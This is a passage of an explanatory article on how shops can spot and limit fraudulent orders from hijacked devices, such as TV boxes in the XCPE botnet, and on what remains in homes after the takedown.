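For devices that place their own orders, the shop can watch for unusual totals. Suppose it normally sells 400 gift cards an hour. If the buyers act independently, the hourly total typically varies by about √400 = 20. If the shop sells 2,400 in an hour, the extra 2,000 orders almost certainly have a common cause.

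However, the common cause may be innocent, such as a newspaper article or a popular AI agent that has started suggesting gift cards. This ambiguity will grow as more people shop through agents. If thousands of customers give the same model similar instructions, their agents may follow the same path through the site and buy the same product at the same hour. Similar behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of a single controller among agents than among people.

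The attacker can also spread the 2,000 orders over a week. This adds about 12 orders an hour and raises the week's total by only 3%, increases small enough for ordinary changes in demand to hide. He doesn't have a week during a limited shoe release, so a shop has a better chance of noticing coordination then.

### Limiting the damage

A shop that can't tell who controls its customers' devices can still limit its loss on each order. If 50,000 hijacked accounts each buy a $50 gift card, the shop loses $2.5 million. Capping gift cards at $5 reduces the loss to $250,000, but annoys everyone who wants to give a larger gift.

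A limit on the total works without counting customers. If the shop delivers at most 1,000 gift cards a day without review, at $50 each, it can lose at most $50,000 that day to unreviewed orders, whether the attacker has fifty devices or ten million. But the attacker can use up the allowance on purpose, and honest customers then have to wait. Delaying delivery also helps, because it gives the real account owners time to notice the orders and cancel them.

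These measures do little for the shoe release. The shop has a fixed number of pairs and gets paid for all of them, so the harm is that a reseller takes pairs meant for other customers.

Asking the owner to approve an order is more useful there, if the attacker doesn't control the device that shows the request. If malware on a TV box tries to buy shoes with the neighbour's account, a request on her uninfected phone will probably surprise her, and she can refuse. Approval on the TV box would be worthless against XCPE, whose operators could see the screen and press the keys. On an infected phone, a fingerprint scan checked by secure hardware would be harder to fake than a tap, though malware could still mislead the owner about what the scan was for.

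If 2% of 50,000 owners approve a request without reading it, the attacker still gets 1,000 orders. Approval also doesn't prevent the use of borrowed addresses, because the reseller orders from their own account and the neighbour never receives an approval request.

### What a takedown leaves in the home

Cutting off a botnet's servers can end criminals' access to millions of devices at once. Google expects the XCPE operation to do this for at least 10 million devices beyond the 1.3 million boxes, because the operation also targeted the servers of Videostrong's criminal customers, who had infected other devices in different ways. Ben Brundage, Synthient's founder, told Krebs on Security that the 1.3 million figure was "highly conservative".

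However, the backdoor remains on the boxes. Uninstalling the app doesn't remove it, because it reinstalls itself from protected storage after a restart. Arntz warns that other criminals could take it over, and advises owners to disconnect a suspect box and ask for clean firmware or a replacement. Synthient recommended wiping or destroying TV boxes infected with Kimwolf. Google hasn't published a full list of XCPE models, so Dana's neighbour may not be able to tell whether she needs to buy a new box.

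Blocking her home IP address would be quicker for the shop, but it would also block the rest of her household, even on other devices. The infected products also included telehealth devices, and cutting their connection could interrupt someone's medical care. EFF points out that the authorities may suspect owners when criminals use their connections.

Her internet provider can help her more easily, because it knows which customer has the address and can contact her. The shop can't identify or contact her unless she is also its customer. Even then, the attacker might delete a warning sent to the account on the infected box before she sees it.
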